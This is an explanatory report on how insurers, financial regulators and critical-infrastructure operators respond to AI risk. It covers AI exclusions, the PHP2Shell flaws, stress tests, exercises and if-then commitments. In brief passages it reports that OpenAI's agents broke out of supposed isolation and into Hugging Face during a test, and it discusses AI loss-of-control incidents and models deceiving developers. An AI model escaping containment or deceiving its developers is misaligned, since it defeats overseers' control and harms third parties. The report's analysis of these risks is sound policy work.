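Brokers, who find insurance for businesses, mostly oppose broad AI exclusions. John Doyle, chief executive of the broker Marsh, said in October 2026 that such exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" and noted that there had been very few claims (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). His colleague Nick Studer argued that AI is becoming part of ordinary business, so nobody will be able to separate it from the other causes of a loss.

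Studer's argument is the stronger of the two. In 2020, almost any insurer would have paid if a delivery driver following a route chosen by AI hit a cyclist. An exclusion that depends on whether AI contributed invites a lawsuit over a routine accident. Doyle's point about claims can support either side, because an insurer with few past claims has little basis for setting a price. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) describes a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits in which businesses that merely use AI hardly appear.

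Lam replies that without exclusions, underwriters "might just walk away from the risk" and refuse to insure a business at all. Wilkins's *Mind Your P's and C's* reports that Mosaic, a specialist insurer, declines to cover language models such as ChatGPT because, as one of its managers put it, AI is "too much of a black box". Other insurers agree with the brokers that policies that don't mention AI are a problem, but their solution is to include it. In Insurance Business' *Insurers rethink policy wording as AI risks rise*, Nick Line of the insurer CFC says his company sees value in "being explicit about how AI is treated".

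An insurer could also limit its total payments for any one failure of a shared model, excluding only the losses it cannot afford. If the insurer with 1,000 policies set that limit at 50 million, it would survive, but each customer would recover 5% of its loss.

### Whom the exclusions protect

Insurers have reacted sooner to AI than they did to cyberattacks. Verisk issued its forms about three years after ChatGPT's release and before AI had caused an insured loss on the scale of NotPetya. The forms give sound protection to insurers that use them.

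Many insurers do not yet use AI exclusions. They have a plausible reason to wait, since policies usually last a year and an insurer can change its wording much faster than a government can pass a law. But a new exclusion does not apply to policies already in force. If the first clear warning is a fault in a widely used model, the insurer will owe money on every policy it has sold that doesn't mention AI. Waiting is reasonable only for an insurer that expects smaller accidents first, and OpenAI's agents caused one in July.

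Competition also encourages insurers to wait. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that aggressive exclusions could make an insurer's policies less attractive. Each insurer may prefer that all of them exclude AI, but none wants to go first. Lloyd's solved this problem for cyber risks by imposing one rule on everyone in its market. Leung and colleagues suggest similar disclosure standards for AI.

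Insurers still have no good excuse for not knowing which AI models their customers depend on. Asking at renewal costs little, loses few customers, and would show how many policies one model's failure could affect. An insurer that has not asked is underreacting if its policies neither explicitly cover nor exclude AI losses.

Exclusions change who pays for the damage AI does without reducing it. Lucas reports that most customers have not checked their policies, so many do not know about the change. When Verisk excluded cyber risks from general liability policies, businesses could already buy separate cyber insurance. As of August 2026, however, state-licensed insurers offered no equivalent replacement to contractors who lost their AI cover, according to Insurance Business' *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*.

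A clear exclusion is still better for customers in one way than a policy that doesn't mention AI, because a business that knows it has no cover can set money aside for losses, change its AI supplier or keep a person checking the work. Insurers could go further and require such precautions in return for cover, as *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management* proposes. AIUC already ties its policy to an audit. LawAI expects that insurers can reduce harm if policymakers help, but it quotes the scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who doubt that insurers will price AI safety risks in a way that makes companies safer.

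Private insurers may never cover the largest AI risks alone. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that AI insurance policies with limits in the billions are possible by 2030, but only if the industry shares incident data and agrees on standards. For catastrophes, it suggests a fund owned jointly by AI developers, or government support. After insurers paid more than $40 billion for the attacks of September 11, 2001, they restricted terrorism cover, and businesses went without it while governments designed support.

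## Banks, hospitals and infrastructure operators

Banks, hospitals and the companies that run power, water, transport and telephone networks have to change their systems while people depend on them, which usually takes longer than changing the wording of an insurance policy at renewal. They need to prepare for failures in their own AI, such as turning down good borrowers or misreading a scan. They also need to prepare for attackers who use AI, who may target them even if they use none themselves.

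Whether caution is good preparation depends on the problem. A hospital that spends three years testing a diagnostic tool protects its patients while it does so, but if it spends three months testing a security update, its computers are open to attack the whole time.

### What Parliament asked of financial regulators

Three-quarters of British financial firms use AI, with insurers and international banks furthest ahead, according to *AI in financial services* (Mitton and Smith, 2026), which summarizes a report by the House of Commons Treasury Committee. The committee, which scrutinizes the finance ministry (HM Treasury), the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), wanted to know whether regulators were doing enough about AI. It took 84 written submissions, as well as letters from six large AI and cloud companies, according to *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on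 AI in financial services* (Regulation Tomorrow, 2026).

In January 2026, a committee of British lawmakers concluded that regulators and the government were not doing enough to manage the risks of AI in financial services. Insurance Journal's *Britain Needs ‘AI Stress Tests’ for Financial Services, Lawmakers Say* (2026) reports that the committee urged regulators to abandon a "wait and see" approach and wanted the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) to run stress tests specific to AI. It also asked the FCA to explain by the end of 2026 how consumer protection rules apply to AI, and how well senior managers must understand the systems they oversee. According to Mortgage Solutions' *Regulators and govt are not doing enough to manage AI risks* (2026), the Treasury had until the same date to designate the major AI and cloud providers as *critical third parties*, which would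 let regulators investigate them.

The committee published the replies on April 16, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026). The Treasury agreed that safe use of AI offered large opportunities. The FCA had already opened a review of AI in retail finance in January. The Bank rejected the criticism. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026), its deputy governor, Sarah Breeden, listed work going back to 2022, including principles for managing the risks of banks' models, meetings with firms, and two scenarios of AI-assisted cyberattacks that an industry group had published for banks to test themselves against.

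Breeden agreed that stress tests were valuable but did not promise the separate AI test that the committee wanted. In a stress test, regulators give banks the same imaginary crisis and calculate whether each would have enough capital to survive it. The Bank was instead studying how AI might affect the economy and markets, so that its existing tests would cover a wide enough range of outcomes. It was also working with other countries on simulations of AI trading agents, which might all sell at once and deepen a market fall.

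This is a reasonable position on financial losses, because a fall in share prices hurts a bank equally whether or not AI caused it. But a capital test cannot show what would happen if several banks relied on one AI provider and it stopped working for three days. Operational and cyber tests can examine that kind of failure. Breeden wrote that the Bank was working to add AI scenarios to them, but gave no date.

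The delay in designating critical third parties is harder to defend. Regulators published the final rules in November 2024, but by April 2026 the Treasury had not designated any company. Breeden explained that officials were still gathering evidence. They didn't need to know how AI would develop to do this, because banks can already say which suppliers they depend on. By the definition used earlier, 17 months without a designation looks like underreaction.

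The Bank of England surveys AI use in finance every two years. If the length of tasks AI can complete kept doubling every seven months, the rate METR measured, it would grow about elevenfold between surveys. That overstates how far the Bank could fall behind, because it also learns from regular contact with firms, and banks adopt AI more slowly than it improves. In April the Bank's Financial Policy Committee judged that firms were not yet using advanced AI in ways that threatened the whole financial system, but that risks would probably increase, "potentially rapidly". It asked for more work on AI agents in payments and financial markets.

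International work has moved at a similar pace. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators and is chaired by the Bank's governor, published its first report on AI in 2017 and others in 2024 and 2025. In 2026 it was working on sound practices for financial firms that adopt AI. Regulators anticipated AI early, but by the spring of 2026 much of their work was study and guidance.

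### An old flaw that AI made dangerous

In October 2026, security researchers disclosed two flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites. The flaws, known together as PHP2Shell, could let an attacker take over a server without logging in. Researchers had found them using AI, and the disclosure tested how fast institutions could respond.

Researchers found several worrying bugs in PHP in 2024, but they stayed unfixed because nobody could exploit them (Whittaker, 2026, *PHP had a rough week for security*). In 2026 the security firm Calif used AI to develop working attacks on the flaws, which were more than ten years old. Wiz, a security company that worked with Calif and OpenAI, reported that one researcher had done in a week what once took an expert team months (Claims Journal, 2026, *Critical PHP Flaws Spur Global Patch Effort, Temporary Shutdowns*).

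*PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) describes the PHP maintainers as a small team. Such a team cannot fix everything, so in 2024 it made sense to leave bugs that nobody could exploit. But that decision depended on how skilled attackers were at the time, and AI was quickly getting better at programming. Banks and hospitals make similar decisions when they accept a known weakness because it would be too hard to exploit. They need to review those decisions as AI improves, even if the weakness has not changed.

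### Shutting down first and updating later

The PHP team told users on October 20 to prepare for an urgent update, and released it at 14:00 UTC the next day. By then, some attackers already knew about the flaws. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Amazon researchers who saw an attempt to exploit them on October 17, against a decoy server they use to watch hackers. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, began blocking suspicious requests about 11 hours before the fix, according to *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today* (Krebs, 2026). Cloudflare counted thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, hundreds of thousands within two hours of it, and eventually millions.

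Many institutions took their websites offline instead of waiting to see whether the attacks would work. Government sites went down in at least nine countries, and more than 30 British government services were still offline the next day. AsiaOne's *Hacking attempts surge as companies, governments rush to patch PHP flaws* (2026) lists shutdowns at the Japanese bank MUFG, the airline ANA, the railway company JR East and Japan's tax agency. The French telecom company Orange also suspended some sites.

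Turning a website off is quick because it requires no testing, but bringing it back takes longer. Finland's state IT provider, Valtori, installed updates overnight but warned that restoring services could take days or weeks because staff had to test each system.

The amount of work also depended on the age of the software. DreamHost, a web hosting company, had updated its whole network within about a day of the release. But the PHP team fixed only versions 8.2 and later. *Hundreds of websites taken offline as concern grows over two PHP vulnerabilities* (Greig, 2026) notes that older versions no longer receive updates. An organization using an older version first had to know that it was doing so, and then had to upgrade its entire website. The security researcher Adrian Sanabria pointed out that PHP also runs inside old routers, storage devices and office equipment, although he considered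 these a low risk if outsiders could not reach them.

These reports cannot show which sector was best prepared, because they mostly name organizations that shut something down, and those that had updated quickly would have had less reason to. Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* measures how quickly servers received the fix, but it sorts them by country, network and PHP version, not by industry.

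### What the attackers achieved

The attackers were slower than officials had feared. *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that German, Dutch and Japanese officials had seen no successful attack by October 22. The attack apparently depends on reaching the same part of a server's memory repeatedly, which is difficult on a busy site because other visitors' requests interfere.

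By October 26, attackers had succeeded against a decoy server that a researcher had set up to make the attack easy. They had not broken into websites on a large scale, although SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* cautions that a company could have been breached without reporting it. Researchers at the security firm Dream later described an AI-assisted campaign that took complete control of 25 servers, including some in a system linked to the US government. In November, another flaw reopened the same route of attack, according to Arghire (2026), *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*.

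After so little damage, some people wonder whether the shutdowns were necessary, and Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the security industry overreacted. The answer depends on how much harm a break-in would have done to each organization. If going offline for two days does a tax agency 1 unit of harm and a break-in would do 50, shutting down is worthwhile when the chance of a break-in during those days is above 2%. On October 21, with attacks under way and experts calling the flaws among the worst ever found in software, it was reasonable to think the chance was that high. If going offline also did a small museum 1 unit of harm but a break-in would do only 2, the chance would have to be above 50%, and leaving its website online was probably right.

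The episode is also a mild test, because most of these organizations could close a website and keep working. A hospital that shut down its patient records system, or a power company that shut down the computers balancing its network, would disrupt the service itself.

### Why careful organizations are slow

Banks, hospitals and utilities have good reasons to update slowly. A faulty update to an infusion pump could give a patient the wrong dose, so the manufacturer and the hospital both need to test each update. A power station may be able to restart some of its control computers only during a planned shutdown. Many banks still run programs written decades ago, and changing one can break others that depend on it. A scanner may also outlast the support for its software, and a hospital with a tight budget will not replace a working scanner just to get a newer operating system.

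Each of these adds to lead time, and attackers are getting faster. The median time from a flaw's publication to its first known use by attackers fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026, according to an analysis on Shadowserver's *Media Coverage* page. Faster reporting could explain part of the fall, and the number of flaws used within a month of publication held steady.

The effect on an organization depends on how often it installs updates. Suppose a flaw is equally likely to become public on any day, attackers first use it a fixed number of days later, and the organization installs the fix at its next scheduled update. The table shows how often the attack would come before the fix.

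| Schedule for updates | Attack after 120 days | Attack after 80 days | Attack after 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once a year | 67% | 78% | 97% |
| Every three months | 0% | 12% | 89% |
| Every month | 0% | 0% | 67% |

Faster attackers make relatively little difference to an organization that updates once a year, because it is already in trouble. An organization that updates every three months goes from completely safe to late almost nine times out of ten, and it would not be able to predict this from its good record until then. AI also helps defenders find flaws before criminals do, but every flaw they find means another update to test.

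In May 2017 WannaCry, malicious software that locked computers and demanded a ransom, disrupted at least a third of National Health Service trusts in England. Two months earlier, Microsoft had released an update that would have blocked it, and the service's digital agency had told trusts to install it. The National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, found that more than half of the disrupted trusts had not been infected. Some had shut down their own systems as a precaution, much as governments did with PHP, and had to cancel appointments. WannaCry did not involve AI, but the infected trusts had been warned and had a fix available, and they did not act in time.

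Safety testing cannot excuse every delay. In May 2024 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reported that more than 70% of the water systems it had inspected since the previous September violated basic legal requirements, such as the one to have a complete emergency plan. Some still used default passwords. The inspected systems may not have been typical, and many small water companies have little money. But changing a password costs almost nothing, so the operators that kept default passwords were underreacting even to ordinary hackers.

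Supervision may explain part of the difference between sectors. The Bank of England can add AI scenarios to cyber tests that British banks already take. In 2023 the EPA tried to make states check cybersecurity during routine inspections of water systems, but it withdrew the requirement that October after several states and two water industry groups sued.

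## What gets organizations to act earlier

The strongest evidence that a remedy for delay can work also comes from bank supervision, where researchers can compare banks that supervisors tested with banks they didn't. Evidence for other remedies comes from correlations, case studies or single events, and most proposals for AI are too new for anyone to have measured their effects.

### Stress tests

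In early 2009 investors did not know which large American banks were close to insolvency. Supervisors estimated what the 19 largest would lose in a recession deeper than forecasters expected, and required ten of them to raise a total of $75 billion. Nine found private investors within six months, according to *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (2025) by Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor who worked at the Treasury in 2009. The government had money ready for any bank that could not raise its own, so supervisors could publish bad results without starting a panic.

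Large banks' main capital ratio has since risen from about 5% to 12% or more. Barr partly credits the tests, but regulators also raised ordinary capital requirements after the crisis.

The 2016 European Union test gives clearer evidence because it covered large banks and left out smaller ones. Each tested bank forecast its own losses in an imaginary recession, and supervisors compared the forecast with their own models. Where the two differed widely, the bank had to change its figures or justify them. Researchers measured credit risk by the average *risk weight* of each bank's lending, a regulatory score that is higher for riskier loans. The two groups' scores had moved together before the test, but afterward the tested banks' average fell by 4.2 percentage points more than the others', from about 44%, according to the World Bank's *The disciplining effect of supervisory scrutiny in the EU-wide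 stress test*. Among the tested banks, the half that supervisors questioned most cut their average risk weight by 5.6 points more than the other half.

Supervisors' questioning seems to have mattered more than the penalties. *The disciplining effect of supervisory scrutiny in the EU-wide stress test* (Kok, Müller and colleagues, 2023) found no similar effect from higher capital charges or from publishing results, and scrutiny worked only at banks that already managed risk well. But large banks calculate many risk weights with their own models, so part of the fall in measured risk may reflect new calculations rather than safer loans.

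A stress test counters several causes of delay. It attaches a cost to imagined losses, which affected the players in Meyer's hurricane games less than real losses did. It also puts a slow-moving danger on the board's agenda by a fixed date and lets outsiders challenge optimistic internal reports like those that misled Nokia's senior managers.

Tested banks become more cautious, which can hurt borrowers. *Lending implications of U.S. bank stress tests* (Acharya, Berger and Roman, 2018) found that tested banks lent less, particularly to riskier borrowers. *How Regulatory Stress Tests Affect Bank Lending* (Bräuning and Fillat, 2021) found that companies that borrowed from banks with worse results then slowed their investment. But other lenders can fill the gap. Research described in UNSW BusinessThink's *How small business lending survives big bank stress tests* found that tested banks lent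 less to small businesses, and found no evidence that small business lending fell overall.

The method suits loan losses because banks have decades of data on them. American Action Forum's *The Evolution of Bank Stress Testing and the Significance of Opening Scenarios* points out that it works poorly for risks with little history, such as cyberattacks. No one has loss data for the failure of a shared AI provider either.

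### A test that nobody updated

In 1992 Congress ordered a stress test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two companies at the center of the US mortgage market. The regulator took almost a decade to write the rule, which took effect in 2002. Both companies held more capital than the test required in all 24 quarters it was in force. In September 2008 the government took them over as insolvent, and they eventually received $187.5 billion from the Treasury.

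The regulator had estimated the test's model from mortgages issued between 1979 and 1997 and never revised it, although lenders had since loosened their standards. Frame, Gerardi and Willen showed in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (2015) that, as a result, actual defaults during the crisis were four to five times the forecast. They rebuilt the model with newer data and a few extra variables, such as credit scores, and found that it would have revealed the capital shortage a year earlier. They chose the extra variables after the crash, but even re-estimating the old model each quarter would have shown expected defaults rising from 2005.

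One likely reason for the neglect is that the law required the regulator to publish the whole model, so any real change meant a cumbersome new rule. This case is the best evidence for the objection that early rules become hard to change. But it doesn't show that regulators should wait to make rules, because this one could have worked if the regulator had been free to revise it.

American bank supervisors now face a similar choice. Bank trade groups sued the Federal Reserve in December 2024 for setting capital requirements with models and scenarios it had not opened to public comment. On September 30, 2026, the Fed's board voted 6–1 to invite comment every year and to average each bank's stress test results over two years (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The board expects the changes to help banks plan by making requirements steadier without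 lowering them overall. Barr, who cast the dissenting vote, had warned that models would become harder to update and that banks would object only to the parts that raised their requirements. He also described banks that bought cheap short-term hedges against a recession like the one in the test. The hedges cut the banks' projected losses by billions of dollars but would have become far too expensive to renew in a real downturn.

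*Stress Testing and Bank Lending*, by Shapiro and Zeng, uses a theoretical model to show that a regulator who cares about lending may make a stress test easy or delay it.

### Venture investments as an alarm

A firm can also try to hear about a new technology sooner by buying small stakes in start-ups, a practice called *corporate venture capital*. *Top Management's Attention to Discontinuous Technological Change* (Maula, Keil and Zahra, 2013) followed established firms in four information and communications sectors and found that senior managers noticed discontinuities sooner if their firms had invested alongside prestigious venture capitalists. The researchers had expected alliances with similar companies to have the opposite effect, since those companies know the same things.

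Corporate venture investing may warn firms of technological change by connecting them with venture capitalists, who talk to buyers the firms do not serve. This would counter both limited attention and the pull of current customers. But the evidence is a correlation, and alert managers may be more likely to make such investments. Ma found in *The Life Cycle of Corporate Venture Capital* that firms usually start venture units after their own innovation has deteriorated and close them when it recovers, so for most firms any warning comes late. Firms that notice a change may also fail to act on it, as did the electric utilities that talked about rooftop solar without adopting it.

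### Separate units

In a 2000 survey of managers running the online businesses of 100 large newspapers, 54% called the internet a powerful or extremely powerful threat, according to the journalism magazine Nieman Reports. Yet about half of the newspapers took more than three-quarters of their online content straight from the printed paper.

Clark Gilbert's *Unbundling the Structure of Inertia* (2005), a set of case studies of newspapers going online, explains how both could be true. It distinguishes *resource rigidity*, a failure to change what an organization spends money on, from *routine rigidity*, a failure to change how it uses the money. Seeing the internet as a threat reduced resource rigidity but increased routine rigidity. Newspapers paid for websites, but managers kept close control and reproduced the paper on a screen. Advice from people outside the industry helped, partly because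 it led newspapers to put the website in a separate unit. The parent company still saw a threat and kept funding the website, while staff in the new unit could treat the internet as an opportunity.

The only replication listed in FORRT's *Unbundling the Structure of Inertia* entry had a mixed result. *Opportunity/Threat Perception and Inertia in Response to Discontinuous Change* (König, Graf-Vlachy and Schöberl, 2021) studied German book retailers and European mobile phone companies, and concluded that "threat" combines two questions: whether managers expect to lose something and whether they feel able to do anything about it. Expecting a loss led managers to commit money only when they felt moderately in control. Expecting a gain could also lead them to commit money, which Gilbert's account does not allow. But a separate unit still encouraged experiments, according to ESCP's digest of the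 study, *Overcoming organizational inertia when a paradigm change is necessary*.

A warning that leaves managers feeling helpless may not lead them to fund any response, so anyone trying to persuade a board should describe both the danger and something the board can do about it.

Setting up a separate unit counters more mechanisms than any other remedy here. The unit is free of the parent's routines and customers, and in Igami's model of the disk drive industry, splitting each incumbent in two roughly halved its delay, though this did not necessarily benefit the owners. The remedy is also hard to apply to public services. A newspaper can run a website alongside its printed paper for ten years, but a tax office cannot let a rival unit collect the same taxes.

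### Exercises

An exercise shows people how the parts of their organization fit together, which Henderson and Clark thought established organizations lose sight of. The US exercise Crimson Contagion did this well in 2019, but the government acted on little of what it learned. British officials rehearsed an influenza pandemic in 2016, in an exercise called Cygnus. By June 2020 they had completed fewer than half of its 22 recommendations, according to the National Audit Office.

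South Korea did better with less time. On December 17, 2019, its disease control agency rehearsed a scenario in which a family came home from China with an unidentified pneumonia. Reuters reported in March 2020 that the agency's specialists had worked out how to identify and test for an unknown virus, and used those methods when COVID-19 arrived a few weeks later. They could apply the lesson without asking for a budget or another department's agreement. They also had recent experience with MERS, another coronavirus, which had killed 38 people in the country in 2015.

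These cases suggest that an exercise helps most when the people taking part have the power to fix the problems it reveals. When they don't, someone has to track whether the recommendations are carried out, as a House subcommittee did for the year 2000 repairs by grading each agency. Three exercises are too few to prove this, and governments rarely publish the results of other exercises.

### Four proposals for AI

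Each of the main proposals for AI would make a particular event the signal to act.

| Proposal | Who proposes it | Warning that triggers it | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitments tied to capability | Holden Karnofsky, and the AI companies that adopted the idea | A test showing that a model can do something dangerous | The developer, which adds safeguards or holds the model back |
| Emergency plans | RAND, a US research institute, and legislators who want powers to halt a model | Signs that an AI system is out of control or part of an attack | Governments, developers and the companies that supply computing power |
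| Mandatory incident reports | The Commons business committee, with versions already law in the EU and California | An accident or a near miss | The developer, then an agency able to investigate |
| Liability | Senator Josh Hawley and some legal scholars | Harm to someone who can sue | Courts, or a legislature that changes the law |

### Commitments tied to capability

Karnofsky, then a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, set out the first idea in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). For example, if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer would have to ensure that users could not easily get that help. People who disagree about when such a model will exist can still agree on what to do if it does. Karnofsky has a personal interest, since he is married to Anthropic's president and has worked at the company since 2025.

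The proposal addresses the best argument for delay, the option value of waiting, because companies pay for expensive safeguards only after a test shows they are needed. Anthropic adopted it in a policy published in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within eight months. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for severe risk, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep the risk below them. California law now requires the largest developers to publish their thresholds, but lets them choose what those thresholds are.

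The trigger has worked at least once. In May 2025 Anthropic added protections to a new model, Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer rule out, based on its tests, that the model would help people make biological or chemical weapons.

But a trigger protects an organization only if it comes early enough. Suppose a company needs 14 months to build a safeguard, and the danger begins when models can complete tasks that take a person 32 hours. If that length doubles every seven months, the company has to start when models reach 8 hours. If it doubles every four months, the fast end of the range the UN panel gave, the company has to start at just under 3 hours, because the 8-hour mark leaves only eight months. A company that set its threshold using the old seven-month trend would then start six months too late, even if it kept its commitment.

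An organization may also tie the trigger to the wrong decision. OpenAI's 2025 policy tied its safeguards for a "high" danger rating mainly to releasing a model, but the company's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.

### Moving the trigger

A company that sets its own threshold can change it when keeping to it becomes difficult. Just before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard that would take effect with the release, so that the standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. OpenAI's April 2025 policy allows it to relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic narrowed its promise to pause training if its safeguards fell behind, arguing that pausing alone would leave less careful developers in the lead.

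Some of these changes may be sensible. Thresholds written in 2023 were guesses, and the mortgage test shows the harm in refusing to revise them. The problem is who decides, and when. A company that revises a threshold a year before reaching it probably has new information, but one that does so in the week of a release has an obvious motive to loosen it. An outside body could approve changes, or a rule could delay any relaxation for six months while letting a company tighten its policy at once. Neither would remove the competitive pressure, which works like preemption in the economic models. If each developer expects a rival to go ahead, a developer that pauses loses its lead and may not prevent the danger, so one company's promise is weaker than a rule that binds all of them.

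Legislators face the opposite risk, that a threshold will stay the same when it should change. EU and California rules identify the most capable models partly by how much computation was used to train them. As developers learn to train equally capable models with less computation, dangerous models may fall below the threshold. European officials can change their threshold without a new law, which the mortgage regulator could not easily do.

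### Emergency plans

RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) divides the work into detecting an incident, warning people who can act, and containing it. The July break-in would have tested all three, since OpenAI believed each agent was isolated.

In a RAND exercise published the same year, players acting as senior US officials faced a large cyberattack and could not tell at first whether a foreign government, criminals or an AI system was behind it. Their preferred response depended heavily on the answer. A plan that begins "if an AI escapes" may therefore go unused during the hours when it would help most. Officials could instead write plans whose first steps respond to effects, such as several hospitals losing their records on the same day.

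The plan counters divided responsibility, but it would probably fail as Crimson Contagion's lessons did, because nobody would be obliged to carry it out, even if it were correct. It also depends on someone knowing which data center is running a system and having the legal power to order it shut down.

### Reports and lawsuits

Near misses are more common than disasters, so pooling them across companies gives each company more experience to learn from than it has alone. This corrects the error in the gambling experiments, where people who saw few results underestimated rare losses.

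Reporting rules fail when they define incidents too narrowly. California's law gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. But loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. An attack like the one on Hugging Face, which hurt nobody, would have to qualify under another category, such as a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a greatly increased risk of catastrophe. A developer's lawyers could still be disputing whether it qualifies after the 15 days have passed. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models covers such events better, giving developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, but signing it is voluntary.

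Liability affects profits, which the other proposals mostly leave unchanged. If a developer has to pay for the harm its models do, delaying preparation becomes more expensive. But a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose an accident that would do $1 trillion of damage has a 1% chance of happening each year, and the developer is worth $100 billion. Preventing the accident is worth $10 billion a year to society but only $1 billion a year to the company's owners. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts award punitive damages in smaller cases that could have become catastrophes. Legislators could also require insurance, although many insurers are now trying to exclude AI from their coverage.

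Liability also works against reporting, because a company that expects a lawsuit has a reason to write down less and report later. A rule like the liability limits that Congress passed for the year 2000 problem could protect a company's reports while leaving it liable for the accident itself.

### Money spent on a shock that does not come

In February 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix, New Jersey, died of a type of flu that scientists linked to the 1918 pandemic. The US government vaccinated more than 40 million people that autumn. The pandemic never came, and officials stopped the program in December after some vaccinated people developed a paralyzing nerve disorder. In their government review, *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg criticized officials for deciding in a single step to make the vaccine and to use it, with no set point at which to reconsider, but did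 not fault them for taking the warning seriously.

The same separation limits the waste in preparing for AI. Suppose full preparation costs 10 and takes four years, but the first two years, spent on planning, hiring and drafting legal powers, cost only 1. An organization that does this part now can finish within two years of a warning. If no warning comes, it has lost 1 instead of 10. The saving depends on at least two years' warning, and recent AI forecasts give little assurance of that. If the warning is likely to be shorter, the organization has to pay for more of the preparation in advance and accept that it may waste the money.
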